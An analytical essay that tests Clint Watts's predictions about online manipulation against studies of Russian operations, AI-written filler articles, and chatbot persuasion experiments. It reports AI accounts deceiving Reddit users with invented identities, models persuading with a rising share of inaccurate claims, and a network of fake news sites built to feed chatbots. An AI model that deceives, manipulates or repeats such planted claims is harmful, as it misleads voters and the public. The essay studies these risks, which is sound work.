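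Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, measured how far its stories travel. They studied 11 that appeared between July 2023 and December 2024, all claiming that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife had bought something extravagant, such as a yacht, a French vineyard or a Bugatti. Such stories are unusually easy to track. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelensky before the Russians did, and that nobody could discuss the Cartier story without using the word "Cartier".

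For each story, the researchers measured what share of the X posts mentioning Zelensky also contained the story's keywords. They did this for the week the story appeared and the four weeks on either side. The effect is the rise above that story's average in the four weeks before release. They made the same comparison for Google searches.

A new story might just have replaced older accusations, so they also had a language model sort 40,000 randomly chosen posts about Zelensky into those that implied he was corrupt, those that rebutted the idea, and the rest. The changes below are in percentage points.

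| | Posts with the story's keywords | Posts implying corruption | Searches with the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average before release** | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| **Week of release** | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| **One week later** | +0.9 | no clear change | +2.5 |
| **Two weeks later** | no clear change | no clear change | +0.8 |

X carried about 75,000 posts a day about Zelensky, so 7.6 per cent of an average week's posts is roughly 40,000. Storm-1516 pays influencers to spread its stories, but they probably could not have written that many. The effect was also brief. Averaged over the whole 18 months, the 11 stories raised the share of posts implying corruption by about one in a hundred. Fact-checkers dealt with nearly every story, often quickly, yet posts supporting the idea that Zelensky was corrupt outnumbered rebuttals by more than 27 to one. Watts had warned in 2019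 that a fake is very hard to counter once people believe it, and these rebuttals were hard even to find among the posts.

The keyword counts include people who were mocking or questioning a story. The language model's labels matched those of human coders on only 73 per cent of the posts the coders checked. Other news in the same week could have contributed to a rise. Bots could have inflated the totals, though the results hardly changed when the researchers dropped the accounts with the fewest followers, which are more likely to be automated.

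The study shows that these stories changed what people talked about, but it did not measure what anyone believed. Warren and colleagues argue that talk alone can matter, because politicians pay attention to what their supporters discuss. One politician, the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine.

They also object to studies like the one by Eady and colleagues, which found no meaningful link between seeing Russian posts in 2016 and changing one's mind. Such a study would count someone who heard a Russian story second-hand, from a friend or a congresswoman, as unexposed. The objection is fair, but it shows only that these studies could have missed an effect on beliefs. Warren and colleagues point out that support for Ukraine has fallen among Republican-leaning Americans but not among Democrats. Prominent Republicans were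 arguing against aid at the same time, so the fall is weak evidence of Storm-1516's influence.

### More articles from the same website

AI gave Storm-1516 a steady supply of filler articles, a less spectacular use of the technology than deepfakes. One of its websites, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet and helped spread the yacht story. It needed a constant flow of other articles to look real. Until September 2023 it copied them, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and from RT, and changed little except the name of the source. On about 20 September, its operators began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media.

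The operators carelessly published some articles with the model's notes still attached. One was an explanation that the article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. Others were scores for a story's importance, which the operators probably used to choose what to publish.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand, and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers then tested twenty articles about the war in Ukraine on 880 Americans, ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets increased readers' agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and readers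 found the site equally credible in both periods.

The operators may have changed other things in September 2023, such as their staff or budget, so AI may not explain all of the increase. The survey also cannot show how many people chose to read DC Weekly. It does show that the site used a now very old model to produce far more text without making it less persuasive.

A comparison with 2016 gives some idea of the labour involved. The Internet Research Agency employed 400 people at its height to produce almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly alone averaged about 650 articles a week over those eight months. But the agency's staff wrote posts and ran false identities, which is harder than rewriting the news.

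### Machines that pass as people

Watts was premature when he said in 2018 that some bots already passed the Turing test, but by 2025 he would have been right. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment that year in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Without those instructions, the figure fell to 36 per cent.

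Those judges knew that one of their partners was a machine. People on social media usually have no such warning. From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the users. The accounts used invented identities to suit the argument, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments.

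Users of the forum award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish it. Their result is the best support for Watts's forecast, because the AI went undetected and people said it had persuaded them. But the forum's users had asked for counter-arguments, which few people go to X or Facebook to find.

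Watts expected manipulation to work more through repetition than through argument. People are more inclined to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists have long known as the illusory truth effect. Propagandists have exploited it by posting the same text from many accounts. With AI they can reword the message each time, a tactic that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines. Fake accounts can also make an opinion look more popular than it is, as the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta explains in the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Full spectrum propaganda explained*.

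His numbers are still hard to take literally. Someone awake for 16 hours would have to read a message every 29 seconds to get through 2,000 in a day. The average feed that Eady and colleagues studied in 2016 was far below that rate.

Large networks of fake accounts exist. In 2026, X took down one with 200,000 accounts, which Warren and Linvill discussed with Jackson and Hendrix. A network that large could reach many people, but we cannot tell from the number of accounts whether they could hold a conversation or whether anyone paid attention to them.

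### Production or distribution

Those who think AI has changed influence operations point mainly to scale and quality. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, said in August 2025 that he had never seen such efficiency, speed and scale, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that Iranian state propagandists have recently used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova has used it to produce articles. She thinks AI can make foreign campaigns larger and better, but considers it still an open question whether they influence public opinion.

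The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues the opposite, that political misinformation is not really an AI problem. Half of the 78 deepfakes it examined were not meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. On this view, a false story succeeds because people want to believe it and someone they follow passes it on, and better software provides neither of these conditions.

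The evidence on Storm-1516 mostly favours the sceptics. While DC Weekly was publishing hundreds of articles a week, the whole operation launched only about one false story a week. If a shortage of text had been holding it back, one would expect many more false stories. The operation paid influencers because it needed their followers. Simple forgeries also remain common. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian fakes imitating trusted news organisations increased by 850 per cent in one year.

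The sceptics' case is weaker for video. Storm-1516's stories usually begin with a witness on camera, and the operation used to need someone willing to play the part. The Talarico videos suggest that it can now generate the witness. That would let it try more stories and drop those that fail, though it would still need to get people to watch the videos.

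## Did manipulation become personal, and who carries it out?

Watts also expected manipulation more personal than fake celebrity videos, which go out to everyone at once. In a talk at George Washington University a week after the book came out, he said that influence would belong to whoever could gather people's personal data and process it fast enough to "deliver the narrative that they know you want" when you are most susceptible to it. Wilson (2018) reported the talk in *Disinformation in the Evolving World of Cyberspace*.

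He had described how this might work two months earlier, in his April 2018 Daily Beast article *How Every Campaign Will Have a Troll Farm of Its Own*. A company would harvest data on blocs of voters and use machine learning to learn what they wanted and where they were emotionally vulnerable. It would then send them tailored messages at the right time, including between elections. He modeled this company on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on more than 80 million Facebook users. He suspected that some of its claims were "digital snake oil" but thought it had the right idea.

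To beat ordinary propaganda, personalised manipulation needs data that reveals something useful about a person, and a message built on that data must persuade the person better than a good general message would. The sender must also recognise the right moment and learn what worked in order to improve the next message. Researchers have tested some of these steps with chatbots, and the results favour learning from what worked over the tailoring that Watts emphasised.

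### Six facts about an opponent

An experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025 seemed to confirm his forecast. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold ten-minute text debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random, and participants debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to choose its arguments.

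Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. With the six facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81 per cent, compared with a human opponent who lacked them. That figure is an increase in odds, not in the number of people persuaded. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human about 64 per cent of the time. Without the facts, its advantage in odds was 22 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Human debaters who had the facts did no better than those who didn't.

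None of these figures isolates the effect of personalisation, which requires comparing GPT-4 with personal details to GPT-4 without them. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49 per cent increase in the odds, with a 95 per cent interval from a 3 per cent decrease to a 128 per cent increase. Each of the two conditions had only 150 debates. GPT-4 with personal details did beat human debaters, but the experiment can't establish that the details were the reason.

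### Facts did more than profiles

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a far larger sample in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. In their study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a given position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

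The researchers personalised the models in three ways. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. They also trained models on past conversations and nine further details about each person, such as age and party, and trained a separate model to use all this information when choosing replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, less than several other changes did, and none of the three methods added more than one point.

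| Change | Added shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Giving the model information about the person** | 0.4 |
| **Training a model with ten times the computing power** | 1.6 |
| **Telling the model to use facts and evidence** | 2.3 |
| **Picking replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models)** | 2.3 |
| **A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it** | 2.9 |
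| **A version of GPT-4o with newer training by OpenAI** | 3.5 |

The most persuasive conversations usually contained the most factual claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, since another model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make facts up than when it argued from information in the ordinary way.

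The fourth row of the table reports the closest test of Watts's feedback loop. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicted which reply would change someone's mind most, then had it choose from at least 12 candidates at every turn. On openly available models, this increased persuasion by about five times as much as personal data did, but on commercial models it added only 0.6 points. It also made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A firm selling manipulation could therefore get good results from a cheap model and a record of what had worked before, without knowing much about its targets.

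The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the 81 per cent figure comes from comparing a machine with people, while the 0.43 points comes from comparing machines with and without personal information. The corrected interval from the debate study is also consistent with a small benefit. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not pile up facts. Choosing the right argument for the person may matter more when there is space for only one. If so, tailoring could be more useful in short social media posts than in long conversations, but neither study tested that.

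Later work is mostly consistent with this picture. The literature review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages matched to someone's personality or values can outperform generic ones, but that large studies find little benefit over a strong generic prompt. The advantage of facts also varies by model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), instructions to use information made the Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models less so.

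In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models using the fact-heavy strategy with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, but the models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they remained less persuasive.

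They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write replies as short and slow as theirs, which cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from producing more material than a person can. Watts was right to put so much weight on speed, though he meant the speed of processing personal data.

### Paid participants and people scrolling

The participants in these studies had agreed to talk and were paid for it. In the 2026 study, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a political message, and most people don't want to discuss immigration policy with a stranger for a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how often people see a message varies much more than how persuasive it is, so reach may matter more than skill.

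The effects also fade. When 2,782 participants rated the same issues again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An effect of 1.9 points is still remarkable for one short chat, but an operator who wanted to change an election would have to reach people close to the vote, or repeatedly.

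Repeated contact may explain some of the effects people attribute to personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations or a profile based on a long survey, and for others it had no information about them. The repeated conversations affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did change how people shared information and sought advice. The study didn't test political persuasion, but an operator who runs a companion or adviser chatbot has more opportunities to persuade than one who buys an advertisement.

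Two parts of Watts's forecast remain largely untested. In all these experiments the researchers chose the moment, so the results don't show how well manipulation works when people are most susceptible. The researchers also had the participants' attention from the start, whereas personal data might help most before persuasion begins, by predicting who will stop scrolling and for what. However, participants in the *Science* study had told the model what they thought and why, which is better information than an operator could usually infer from someone's likes, and even this added less than half a point.

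### Troll farms for hire

In the Daily Beast article, Watts expected a new industry, which he called trolling-as-a-service, to carry out this manipulation. Its firms would analyse an audience, run false accounts and attack opponents for a client. They would get personal data through third parties, stay within the platforms' rules, and give the client a way to deny involvement. They would also employ people to stage rallies and hackers to steal from the client's rivals. He thought Western campaigns, lobbyists and companies would be the main customers because they could afford the best technology. He wrote that authoritarian governments had limited technical know-how and were not the ones to worry about most.

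Watts's *Five Generations of Online Manipulation*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in March 2019, places this industry in a longer history. Hackers came first, stealing secrets and publishing them. Extremists then learned to recruit across many platforms, and Russia followed by combining hacking, state media and false accounts. He thought the fourth generation, trolling-as-a-service, was already under way. In the fifth, governments and corporations would own the system itself. He expected states to wall off their own parts of the internet and use AI to search citizens' data for dissent. Western companies that wanted access to China would then adopt its methods and use them at home.

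Firms of the kind he described exist. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents described a system that collects social media data, profiles people and generates messages to suit them. They also showed that the company had gathered material on 117 members of the US Congress. According to the researchers, GoLaxy had worked on influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company denied this, and the documents did not show a campaign inside the United States.

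In April 2025, Anthropic reported a smaller operation in which a commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 false political accounts on Facebook and X for clients with interests in several countries. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or ignore a post. None of the content went viral, though the operator seems to have wanted steady engagement more than viral posts.

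These cases support Watts's forecast that manipulation would become a service. They are much weaker evidence that every campaign would buy it, since neither case involved an American candidate or included the hackers and staged rallies he had expected from the same supplier. GoLaxy also counts against his view of authoritarian governments, because it has close ties to the Chinese state and its system, as described, is more like his personalised machine than anything Cambridge Analytica is known to have built.

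Watts's fifth generation is harder to assess because it covers so much, from censorship to social scoring. One part has become more plausible. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone can use persuasive AI, its makers will gain power because they can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. They present this as a risk and do not claim that any company is doing it.

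### Russians or other Americans

Watts was already more worried about Americans than about Russians when the book came out. He told Fresh Air on 6 June 2018 that "we don't need to worry about Russian disinformation" that year. He said that American politicians, campaigns and public relations firms were copying Russia's methods, and that Russia no longer had to invent fake news because Americans made plenty. His example was "spygate", the false story that the Obama administration had planted a spy in Trump's campaign. The same day, he told PBS NewsHour that the Russians would not try again that year, because they had nothing they really wanted beyond keeping their audience and influence.

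In October 2018, federal prosecutors charged Elena Khusyaynova, a Russian accountant, with conspiring to interfere in American politics. Fortune (2018) reported that these were the first charges connected with that year's midterms. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Russian National Charged with Interfering in U.S. Political System*, alleged that she managed the finances of Project Lakhta, an umbrella operation funded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman behind the Internet Research Agency. The operation's accounts, which posed as Americans, had argued for and against candidates in the 2018 elections.

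The project appears to have been growing, judging by its budget. Prosecutors alleged a proposed budget of more than $35 million from January 2016 to June 2018, including more than $10 million for the last six months. That is roughly $1 million a month in 2016 and 2017 and $1.7 million a month in the first half of 2018. Only part of the money was for the United States, and the announcement doesn't give that share for either period, so the American operation may not have grown as fast.

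Watts was therefore wrong if he meant that Russia would leave the midterms alone. By July he was more careful, saying in New England Public Media's *Russian Influence Operations* that Russia was "still there" but could just amplify conspiracy theories that Americans had started. The charges fit this version fairly well. Americans were already arguing about most of the subjects they list, such as gun control, immigration and protests during the national anthem, and the accounts often took both sides. The prosecutors did not allege any effect on an election result.

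Russia has kept trying since, often through real Americans. In 2020 it recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and in 2024 it funnelled money to right-leaning influencers with large followings, as Jessica Brandt recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Brandt previously ran the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence. Both schemes used audiences that Americans had built, which supports Watts's view that domestic voices have greater reach. But they make it hard to apply his distinction between Russian and American disinformation, because a Russian story may have an American author who believes it.

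### Stories for chatbots to repeat

In the Daily Beast article, the university talk and the five generations, Watts described operators trying to reach people directly or through social media. By 2026 false stories were also reaching people through chatbots, which search the web and summarise what they find.

The fake video accusing James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, of sexual abuse got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked whether anyone had accused him of such abuse. The AI summary at the top of Google's search results also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the accusation. Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms the month before.

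The chatbots failed when little reliable information was available. A false claim can be online for hours before any journalist checks it, and a search during that time mostly finds the claim itself. Researchers call this gap a data void. Search engines had the same weakness in the 2010s, when they sometimes returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects few reliable outlets had covered. A chatbot can make the problem worse by turning a doubtful post into a direct answer. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people in a fictional scenario, suggests that people are more willing to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, even when the assistant has no information about them.

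Brandt thinks the Russian operation may have benefited from the chatbots by accident. The people behind a network of fake local news sites clearly targeted chatbots. Johnson (2026) reports in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* that VisionHeight, an Israeli security firm, first found 37 sites in six states and then traced the network to at least 14 states. The sites had names like Wolverine State Report and Peach State Bulletin, and they cited one another as sources. Their articles, which would have bored human readers, repeated hundreds of times that a particular candidate was "the stronger choice" for voters who cared about housing, taxes or some other issue. Many news organisations block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, but these sites specifically allowed them.

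This method spares the operator much of the work Watts forecast, such as collecting a voter's data, inferring what she cares about and guessing when she will be receptive. The voter tells the chatbot that she cares about housing and asks whom to vote for, and the site already contains an answer to that question.

It is less clear how often the answer reaches users. VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search service, had cited one of the sites, Tarheel State Report, as its first source for an answer. Most of the firm's research concerned AI answers in Google search. The firm did not identify the sites' operator, which could be a foreign government, an American campaign or a company working for either.
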